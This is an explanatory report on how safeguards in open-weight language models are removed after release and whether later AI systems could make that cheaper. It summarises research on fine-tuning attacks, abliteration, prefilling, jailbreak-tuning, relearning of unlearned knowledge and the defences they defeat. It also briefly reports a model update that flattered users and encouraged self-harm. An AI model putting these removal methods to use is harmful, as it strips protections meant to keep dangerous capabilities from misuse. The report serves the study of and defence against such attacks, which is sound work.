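# How later AI systems could weaken the safeguards of models whose weights are already public

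## What a released model's safeguards are and why they cannot be updated

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.AI have all released models this way. Before release, developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. These protections stay as they were on release day, while the AI systems that someone could use to remove them keep improving. Researchers have begun to test how much easier the newer systems make this.

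### What a developer gives away with the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the weights from the architecture, which is the code describing the model's structure, and from the inference code, which runs the model. Inference code is easy to write, and a chatbot can produce it, but the weights are expensive to produce. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of $30 million to $90 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished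 model on a smaller set of examples, typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore modify the model for the price of fine-tuning alone.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can screen customers, watch for abuse and change the model at any time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

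A developer who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and Seger and colleagues point out that people who want to exploit the flaw have reason not to. The developer also cannot see who is running the model or for what. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that taking down the download page can slow the model's spread, and that a safer replacement may make the old model obsolete sooner. Existing copies still keep working. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint paper from Concordia AI and Z.AI, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never take them back.

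After release, developers also can't enforce protections that sit outside the model. Many developers run filters that check each request and answer, and they sometimes publish these filters with the weights. Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the filters off. Published filters still guard against accidents and against misuse by people who don't change the default setup, but a determined attacker faces only the safeguards in the weights.

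### Four kinds of safeguard, and how people undo them

The usual safeguard is refusal training. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests. This training does not remove information about the dangerous subject from the model.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove something a model has already learned, such as facts about dangerous pathogens, while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning methods have tended to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it.

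Data filtering acts earlier than either, by removing hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this at length in *Deep Ignorance*. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part, says filtering is more than ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), endorsed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly lists filtering as the safeguard hardest to remove after release. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but much less well for dispositions such as a tendency to refuse.

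Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the other protections harder to remove. Developers may, for instance, simulate attacks on the model during training and adjust the weights so that the attacks fail or take much longer. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make removal laborious. The strength of a safeguard is therefore measured by the amount of data, computing and skill needed to remove it.

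People remove safeguards mostly by fine-tuning. Training on a fairly small set of examples in which the model complies with harmful requests can outweigh its refusal training, and Tse and colleagues note that ordinary, harmless training data sometimes does the same by accident. Fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that unlearning removed or filtering left out, which researchers call relearning. Another method, abliteration, edits the weights directly, without ordinary training, to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. By late 2025, Hugging Face hosted some 7,000 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, according to Casper's conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.

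O'Brien and colleagues, drawing on Jain and colleagues (2023), give a plausible explanation for why so little training is enough to remove safeguards. Fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" of behaviour on top of them, and a little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper and revives the abilities. Refusal training and most unlearning are forms of fine-tuning, so they share this weakness. A model that never saw the hazardous text has no hidden ability to revive, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

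### Why strength measured at release is an upper estimate

The concern about later AI systems rests on a short argument.

1. The safeguard in a given copy of the weights is fixed on release day.
2. Whoever tested the safeguard measured its strength against the attacks and the attackers of that time.
3. Later AI systems may give attackers better training examples, better methods or better help.
4. The measured strength is therefore an upper estimate of the strength that the safeguard will have in later years.

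A little notation shows what the conclusion depends on. Let M be the cost of undoing the safeguard as testers measured it before release, and let S(t) be the cost, t years after release, of the cheapest way to undo it that anyone then knows. Testers try only some of the possible attacks, so M is at least as large as S(0). Attackers do not lose old methods when they gain new ones, so S(t) stays level or falls as long as the prices of what they need do not rise:

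M ≥ S(0) ≥ S(t)

Attacks could become more expensive if computing becomes scarcer, or if a closed AI system that helps with some step today stops helping, as it may once its owner notices. Published methods and downloaded tools seem unlikely to become more expensive to use again.

The gap between M and S(0) can be large before any later system appears. Developers of defences have often reported that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. But many defences have been broken, and Casper and colleagues know of none that has held beyond several hundred steps of fine-tuning once other researchers attacked it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) addresses this gap by calling for safeguards that withstand real-world deployment as well as idealised tests.

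M can also understate how well a safeguard holds against people with less skill. Testers usually report the number of training steps or examples an attack used, but not the skill it required. An expert team may take an afternoon to break a safeguard that would have stopped most other people permanently. Later systems could bring those people closer to the experts' level. The inequality holds for the best-informed attacker, but it gives little information about how many attackers there are.

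Later AI systems can do little to weaken a safeguard that was already easy to remove on release day. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of examples. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* puts the number at fewer than 100. The concern about later systems therefore matters little for refusal training, which was weak from the start. It applies mostly to safeguards that take real effort to undo, which at present means filtered training data and perhaps the best tamper-resistant methods. The concern would also matter less if attackers preferred newer, more capable open models to old ones, but researchers disagree about whether they will.

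Only the third step needs evidence about the world that is hard to get, and the other steps are nearly true by definition. Because current safeguards are fragile, Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of the remaining risk should include more uncertainty for open-weight models than for models behind a company's controlled interface.

### The worry in early writing on open release

Parts of this argument were in print by late 2023. Seger and colleagues observed that once people can fine-tune a model and combine it with other systems, its range of behaviour can shift in ways that nobody can test before release. Davidson and colleagues, who studied cheap improvements to finished models, concluded that "measurements of a model's dangerous capabilities should be treated as a lower bound". They expected future improvements to include better training data written by AI systems. They recommended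 a safety buffer, in which developers apply protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one that worries them.

Davidson and colleagues studied what a model can do and said little about safeguards. But the two are linked, because a lower bound on the danger that someone can draw out of a model implies an upper bound on the protection its safeguards provide. They also thought that developers might need a smaller buffer if they monitored how customers used the model and intervened when somebody enhanced it in a risky way. Developers lose that option once the weights are public.

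*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) is the closest of the three papers to the present concern because it deals specifically with downloadable models. Some researchers had found that synthetic data (training examples written by an AI model) improves smaller models substantially, while others had found that it improves only the style of their answers. Chan and colleagues wrote that "it is plausible that the effectiveness of synthetic data will increase over time", in which case the cost of building a specialised fine-tuning set could fall greatly. This was a forecast, and none of the three papers includes an experiment testing an old safeguard against a newer AI system.

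### What an attack costs, and which part each route would lower

Seger and colleagues write that fine-tuning a model towards dangerous abilities requires a suitable set of examples, computing power, and technical expertise. If the model has defences designed to resist fine-tuning, it also requires a method that works against the particular defence. Later AI systems could make these requirements easier to meet in three ways.

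| Part of the cost | What the attacker needs | Route that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Suitable text to train the model on | Newer models write training data for older ones |
| Method | A procedure that defeats this particular defence | AI agents search for new attacks |
| Skill | The ability to carry out the procedure and fix what goes wrong | Ready-made tools, or guidance from an AI system |
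| Computing | Chips, and time on them | None directly |

An attacker needs all four, so making one of them cheaper changes the outcome only for people whom that one was holding back.

The age of the weights matters most directly for the supply of training examples. Davidson and colleagues discuss Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that its makers fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This improved the model about as much as ten times the training compute would have, while using about 2.5 percent of the original amount. They add that the technique cannot improve the largest existing models, since it requires a better model as teacher. For published weights, that restriction loosens over time as better teachers appear. Often one exists on the day of release, given the estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that open-weight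 models run 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Casper and colleagues call it unclear whether the supply of examples holds attackers back at all. It probably does not when the goal is to remove refusal training, since, as Tse and colleagues note, a model can write the examples that undo its own training. To teach a model a subject it never learned, an attacker needs a large amount of accurate text about it and a teacher that is willing and able to supply that text.

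Finding a method that weakens a model's safeguards takes trial and error. Even a standard fine-tuning attack has many settings. Casper and colleagues report that defences that hold against some attacks fail against others, and testing every combination would take too much computing. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps with tools, could run such trials on its own. Anyone who finds a working method can then publish it for others to use.

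Seger and colleagues judged in 2023 that the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning was enough for fine-tuning, though some practical experience helps when training goes wrong. Most people lack that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise assumes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the concern. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They show that these differences in skill and resources protect less than they seem to, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Tools and AI guidance therefore matter most where nobody has yet published a stripped copy that does what the attacker wants.

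None of the three routes makes an hour of computing cheaper, though better examples or a better method may let an attacker use fewer hours. The price itself falls for other reasons. Chan and colleagues describe techniques that adjust only a tiny fraction of a model's parameters and store the numbers at lower precision, which together cut the memory needed for fine-tuning about fifteenfold. Attacks on many models are already cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. But running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, which would benefit least from amateur tools and cheap examples.

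## Tamper-resistant training and the attacks that came after it

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering in the past several years, and other researchers have since attacked some of them. The results give a rough base rate for how safeguards fare against attacks their developers did not try. Humans devised nearly all of these attacks, so the results show how much of their measured strength safeguards lose even when attackers have no help from later AI systems.

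### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which appears in almost every later comparison of these defences.

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text. Training then runs in two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the current weights for 64 steps to bring back the forbidden ability. The outer loop measures how much of that ability has returned and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would recover less. In the main experiments, the outer loop ran 750 times.

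In simplified form, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · [average of R(a(θ)) over all attacks a in A] + λ₂ · K(θ)

A is the set of simulated attacks, and a(θ) is the weights after attack a. R is high when the attacked model has regained the forbidden ability. K is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities before any attack. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between R and K.

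The choice of R mattered a great deal. Earlier work tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained this way produced a huge error for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They had more success training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, and the effect lasted through the whole simulated attack.

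The average in the formula covers only the attacks in A, so training may or may not protect the model against other attacks, as the paper's results show. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, answered 70.5 percent of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, where guessing gives 25 percent. After fine-tuning attacks, models with four other defences scored 61 to 66 percent on average, and the model with TAR scored 35 percent. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left the TAR model's score at 30 percent or lower, while four pushed it to 60 percent or higher. The successful attacks included kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the ones in A.

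Tamirisa and colleagues expected that further work could easily fix these gaps, and they showed they could patch particular ones. They had also added to their test set any attack they found that broke an intermediate version of the defence. This strengthens a defence, but only against attacks that somebody has already thought of.

TAR also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. Casper and colleagues say this is typical, since techniques that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's knowledge and fluency. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After attack, 63.9 percent of harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent against a model with ordinary refusal training.

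### Running the same tests again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that the defended model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR preprint had claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but the published version, which appeared at the same conference as the retest, claims resistance to hundreds.

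Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise using the developers' released weights, code, data and attack settings. Their only change was to put the fine-tuning examples in random order, and they ran each attack five times. At two of the original settings, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the same model without the defence. TAR had the same problem when they reran three of its original attacks with different random seeds.

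An attacker can keep trying, so a small chance of breaking the safeguard on each run adds up. If a single run succeeds with probability q, then n independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 20 percent, five runs have about a 67 percent chance of at least one success. A developer who reports one run, or the average of several, is therefore not measuring how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

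Qi and colleagues list other problems with the evaluations. The results changed with a different implementation of the same training procedure, slight changes to the attack's configuration, or a small change to the format of the test questions. Evaluations could also miss side effects of the defence.

They recommend narrower claims, like the ratings for residential safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

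None of this needed a new kind of attack. In the notation of the previous section, the retest mostly exposed the gap between M, the developers' measure of the effort needed to remove the safeguards, and S(0), the effort actually needed on release day. This makes the record harder to use as a base rate, because much of the fall in measured strength after release comes from attacks that were already available but that nobody had tried properly.

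### Broader tests in 2026

The durability study covered two defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a common test on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that each had an added defence, one of which was TAR. The nine kinds of tampering ranged from harmless fine-tuning to fine-tuning on harmful examples and direct interference with a model's internal activity.

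For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 variants and kept the most harmful result of those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because when Hossain and colleagues removed it, some attacked models looked very harmful but had lost so much ability that they might be of little practical use.

The test scored answers from 0 to 1 by how fully they complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they were. For all 21 models, the most severe attack produced a score above 0.74. The added defences largely failed to withstand the search. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, a form of fine-tuning that borrows techniques from jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, had no consistent effect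 on tamper resistance, and its effects in the Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen3 family were opposite.

TamperBench concentrated on refusals, so its results say little about data filtering.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav questioned the assumption behind TAR and similar defences that an attacker will use fine-tuning to teach the model harmful behaviour. Refusal training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place, so an attacker may only need the model to stop refusing.

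Kuo and colleagues therefore tried two attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One was abliteration, which public tools now automate. The other was prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer so that it continues from there. They tested both on TAR and on SEAM, a defence that makes hostile fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Across models and benchmarks, they report that success rates rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. Abliteration did most of the damage to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

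| Defence added to the model | Harmful requests answered before attack, range over three benchmarks | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond refusal training | 5–13% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 26–62% |

TAR held up better than SEAM, but its figures are hard to interpret. On one benchmark, the TAR model complied with 29 percent of requests before any attack. The paper also gives two figures for TAR after abliteration on that benchmark, 33 percent in one table and 77 percent in another. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR model with shorter simulated attacks than the original. They also trained it to protect refusals, where the original TAR had shown only small gains. Their results therefore provide little evidence about TAR as a safeguard on knowledge.

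A request also counted as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked on it, which overstates what a single attempt achieves. However, a search about a tenth of the size still reached roughly 85 percent of the full search's success rate on average.

Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the training, which lowered the success of their attacks by 10 to 20 percent. According to a later paper on another defence, Fool's Gold, variants of abliteration still got past this improved version 49 to 68 percent of the time. These attacks were also old, since researchers had described abliteration in 2024, the year of the TAR preprint, and Kuo and colleagues call both of their methods well known.

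### PATCHER and longer simulated attacks

TAR simulates a new attack for almost every adjustment to the model, so long simulated attacks take too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses attacks to avoid this. PATCHER runs one simulated attack of several hundred steps and records the total change in the weights. It then trains the model to stay safe with that change added to its weights, and reuses the change for as many as 1,000 adjustments before simulating another attack.

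A mathematical argument in the paper explains why longer simulations should help. The defender's training follows a signal that only approximates the one it should follow, and the relative error of that signal has an upper bound of roughly

η · [c₁ · T_real + c₂ · (T_real − T_sim)]

where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), T_real is the length of the real attack, T_sim is the length of the simulated one, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. The defender can shrink the second term by simulating longer attacks. But the attacker picks T_real after release, with the defender's choice already fixed. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is about this problem, as its subtitle, "Why Defenses Against Malicious Finetuning Erode Under Continued Training", makes plain. The bound also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data as the simulated one.

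The results fit both parts of this argument. The main tests used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the attack data came from the same collection as the training data, PATCHER cut attack success on one benchmark to 18 percent, compared with 56 percent for ordinary safety training, and cut it by more than half on two others. Three earlier defences, Vaccine, Booster and TAR, all did worse than ordinary safety training.

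PATCHER's average advantage over the next-best method fell to 37 and 20 percent when the attack data came from two unfamiliar collections. In the worst case, 71 percent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 76 percent without PATCHER. Protection also weakened as the attack set grew, and simulating attacks beyond about 300 steps brought diminishing gains.

The attack data in PATCHER's main tests consisted mostly of harmless maths problems. This resembles an attempt to slip harmful data past a company's fine-tuning service. People who hold the weights have no reason to dilute their data, which is why the jailbreak-tuning attacks in TamperBench used only harmful examples. An appendix to the PATCHER paper covers other mixtures, larger models and attacks adapted to the defence, but the paper's headline figures come from the milder attack with mostly harmless data.

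TAR finished last in this comparison but ahead of SEAM in the one by Kuo and colleagues. A defence's rank evidently depends a lot on who reimplemented it and which attacks they chose.

Two other papers deal with data that the defender has not seen. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) distinguishes whether a safeguard blocks harmful examples that its developers did not use to build it from whether it survives further training once some examples get through. It concludes that survival depends on how much of the harmful training signal the safeguard covers. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether someone can later teach the model a forbidden capability with clean data that does not overlap with the defender's. These questions become more pressing if later AI systems can write new training examples on demand.

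### Fool's Gold: letting the attack succeed and corrupting the answers

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, instead assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals. The defence trains the model under simulated abliteration to give fluent answers in which at least one critical detail is wrong. The untouched model still refuses, and the false answers appear only after tampering. An attacker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has to check everything, which is expensive in chemistry or biology.

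Russinovich used a harmless marker phrase to test whether training could tie a behaviour to the attacked state in this way. Russinovich trained one model to print the phrase while simulated abliteration was active, and another to print it in the ordinary state. The first model printed it in 0.55 percent of its answers before a real attack and 99.98 percent afterwards. The second printed it in 78 percent before and 0.14 percent afterwards.

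Russinovich then applied the defence to eight models from five families, and seven met his preregistered criteria. When he attacked those seven, 51 to 90 percent of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under the same attack.

The defence's developer tested it against a wider range of attacks than most developers do, with mixed results. Five variants of abliteration did not remove the false answers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying, more than half of its answers were still flawed, because a confident false answer earns the reward as easily as a true one.

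By taking the most common value for each detail across 64 answers to the same question, he could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8 percent of the test requests on one model and 62.5 percent on another. He considers the second figure an important failure of the defence.

The test most relevant to later AI systems used information from outside the defended model. Russinovich fine-tuned the model on unchecked answers from a different public model whose refusals someone had already removed. The share of flawed answers fell from 83 to 30 percent, and the share of critical details the model got right rose from 16 to 38 percent. An undefended model that went through the same fine-tuning also reached 38 percent, so the correct details came mainly from the other model's answers. When he repeated the test with deliberately falsified answers, the fine-tuning repaired nothing.

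The gains also depend on who judges the answers. GPT-4.1 decided which answers had fatal flaws. A human expert confirmed 86 percent of those verdicts, but also found flaws in many answers that GPT-4.1 had passed, for both defended and undefended models. Adjusting for the expert's judgements cuts the estimated benefit roughly in half, though it stays positive.

The defence also does not stop jailbreaks of the unmodified model, and it cannot protect a model if an undefended version is already public. Russinovich had not tested it against recent adaptive fine-tuning attacks, which he says defeat tamper-resistance defences as a class.

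### What a defence that nobody has broken can show

The studies above include outside tests of seven defences: RepNoise, SEAM, TAR and the four others in TamperBench. Testers found a strong attack on each of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating the next outcome from a run of identical ones, would put the chance of their finding one on an eighth defence at 8 in 9.

That figure is only a rough guide. The seven defences share design ideas, so they probably count as fewer than seven independent cases. Researchers are also more likely to publish a successful attack than a failed one. The estimate covers defences that developers add after training and should not be applied to data filtering.

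The harder people have tried and failed to break a defence, the stronger the evidence that it works. If nobody outside the original team has attacked it, a weak defence will look the same as a strong one. Even a serious failed attempt shows only that the defence held on a particular model, against particular kinds of attack, with a given amount of resources and number of retries. O'Brien and colleagues compiled the number of fine-tuning steps used in earlier tests and found the figures hard to compare because the models, data and settings differed. AI systems that search for attacks could reduce the resources needed for a serious attempt, which would help both developers who use them before release and attackers who use them afterwards.

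### Whether raising the cost is enough

A common reply is that a defence can be worth having even if somebody eventually breaks it. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still make removing safeguards harder for some attackers. Tse and colleagues describe the goal as making removal take an amount of computing closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. A defence would not need to do better than that, because an attacker with that much computing could train a model without safeguards from scratch, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out. Current defences are far from reaching this goal.

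Defences that fail against experts can still help. Some people accidentally remove safeguards when they fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose, and such a defence might prevent that. It may also stop people who would give up after trying one simple attack. On one benchmark in the tests by Kuo and colleagues, abliteration got answers to 85 percent of harmful requests from the undefended model and 26 percent from the one with TAR.

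Most defences only slow down the first attacker, because others can download the copy with the defence removed. Meanwhile, every honest user gets a model that is less capable in general, so a developer who competes on ability has a reason to skip the defence.

Fool's Gold makes work for everyone who downloads a stripped copy, because the copy still gives false answers and each person has to check them again. The false answers also reach innocent people who use a modified copy without knowing its history. In an audit, 6.9 percent of the defended models' answers were potentially more dangerous than the correct procedure, compared with 1.3 percent of flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

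How hard it is to repair such a model also depends on the answers other models can provide. Russinovich's repair test used answers from a model that was public at the time. A later, more knowledgeable model might give more accurate answers, and one person could then make the repair and publish the repaired model for everyone else.

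## Models trained without hazardous text, and whether generated text can replace it

The defences in the previous section protect models that have already been trained on hazardous material. Data filtering removes that material before training. Its main public test is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in August 2025. They trained several language models from scratch, most of them on filtered text, and then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed.

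### How the filter worked

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same design, and each trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The first 500 billion came from a large collection of web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. Since only the filtering differed, O'Brien and colleagues could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter.

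The filter had two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of about 6,000 terms typical of writing on the target subject. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, compiled the list from 24,453 biology papers with both harmful and useful applications. These papers accompany WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant biology, and researchers use them as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous text. About 92 percent of the web documents passed this check. A small classifier could then read the rest and discard those that concerned the subject. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

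O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the web documents and 9.4 percent of the later material. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier on the later material and removed only 5 percent of it.

Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46 percent of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, the baseline method, lowered scores even more. Circuit breaking trains a finished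 model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity.

Filtering reduced the models' general ability only slightly, and far less than TAR did. O'Brien and colleagues report no overall loss outside biology, although their summary mentions that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on a general knowledge test.

### What 300 million tokens of fine-tuning recovered

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers themselves, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Every model's score rose, but at the end the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of the same training.

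The difference was even clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained nothing aimed at the subject. This fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

The attackers in this experiment had nearly ideal data, because experts had selected the papers and the test questions came from the same body of work. The result shows how much training an attacker needs with the right text, but not how hard that text is to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the filter provides resistance. They expect that enough good data would defeat it, but hope it will hold against "data-scarce actors".

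The models were also weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they did not turn any of the models into chat assistants. A stronger model might learn a missing subject faster, and other attacks might work better. When the testers optimised changes to the models' internal activity, the filtered models did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, though not when the options were scored separately.

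### Supplying the text in the prompt, and a failed defence with false documents

Filtering the training data keeps a subject out of the weights, but a model can still use text about it in the prompt. With help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers on the subject. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the relevant text in the prompt.

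How much access to the missing text weakens the safeguard depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. On a long project, though, the model may have to know what to look for. Human experts search the web better than novices, and models that lack the relevant knowledge may likewise search worse than models that have it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

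O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers, either with errors that a non-expert would miss or with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the last part of training. The models seemed to learn the subject slightly more slowly under attack, but the method showed no convincing gain over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess well on the test without teaching them any true facts. That possibility makes a higher score after training on generated text hard to interpret, whether a defender or an attacker generated the text.

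### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning aims at the same result as filtering but starts from a model that has already learned the subject. Hu, Fu and colleagues made this difference clear in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), where they tried to bring back unlearned knowledge without supplying it. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on a small set of general background paragraphs that a GPT model had written from public articles. None directly answered any of the test questions.

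An AI judge then rated the answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 5.9. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1.0 and 1.7, and the background paragraphs raised it back to between 5.1 and 5.2. These figures are for a form of unlearning that changes few parameters and is especially easy to reverse, but unlearning across the whole model failed in much the same way. One method, which corrupts a single layer of the network, held up better on sentence completion than on multiple-choice questions.

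Hu and colleagues explain this with a toy experiment. They trained a model to memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. Next they retrained it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again, although the fragments didn't contain that name. With the most retraining, the model recovered the pair in every trial if it had appeared seven times in a list, but never if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had not removed the link between them, so raising the probability of one name also raised the probability of the other.

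The new text can restore unlearned knowledge even if it is about a different subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect to similar sentence structure, and describes an earlier case in which training on chemistry questions brought back unlearned knowledge of business. Similarly, in *Deep Ignorance*, training on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking. An attacker hardly needs a later AI system for knowledge that can be restored this way, since GPT-written text was already sufficient in 2024.

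### Distillation turns hidden knowledge into missing knowledge

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether better unlearning could solve the problem by giving it the best possible target, the outputs of a model that had never learned the material. In one setting, a small model had learned English and Korean, and a second model of the same design had learned only English. They trained the first model to copy the second's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable in both languages, then fine-tuned both on Korean. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster, which showed that its weights still held the language.

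A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, a process called distillation. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. Lee and colleagues then replaced the ideal target with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and distilling these into a fresh model still made relearning much slower. Distillation passes on the teacher's behavior but not abilities missing from its outputs.

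Since distilling into a fresh model costs about as much as training one, they also tried a cheaper compromise. It damages the unlearned weights θ and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the old weights are gone). More damage made the knowledge harder to recover and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered text, for 60 to 80 percent of the computing, and needed labels on only 0.01 percent of the training data.

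That result comes from small models and artificial tasks. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, it slowed the relearning of WMDP subjects but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by almost 5 percent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. They attribute the drop to the short repair phase, which used a tiny fraction of the original training text.

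The experiment shows how hidden knowledge differs from absent knowledge in practice. A tester cannot tell them apart by asking the model questions, because both produce the same answers, but further training reveals the difference. Hidden knowledge returns after training on a little text, sometimes on another subject, while absent knowledge has to come from the new text itself.

In practice, models trained on filtered data lack hazardous knowledge to varying degrees. Filters miss some documents, and the models learn part of what was removed from permitted text on related subjects.

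### Successors and retests in 2026

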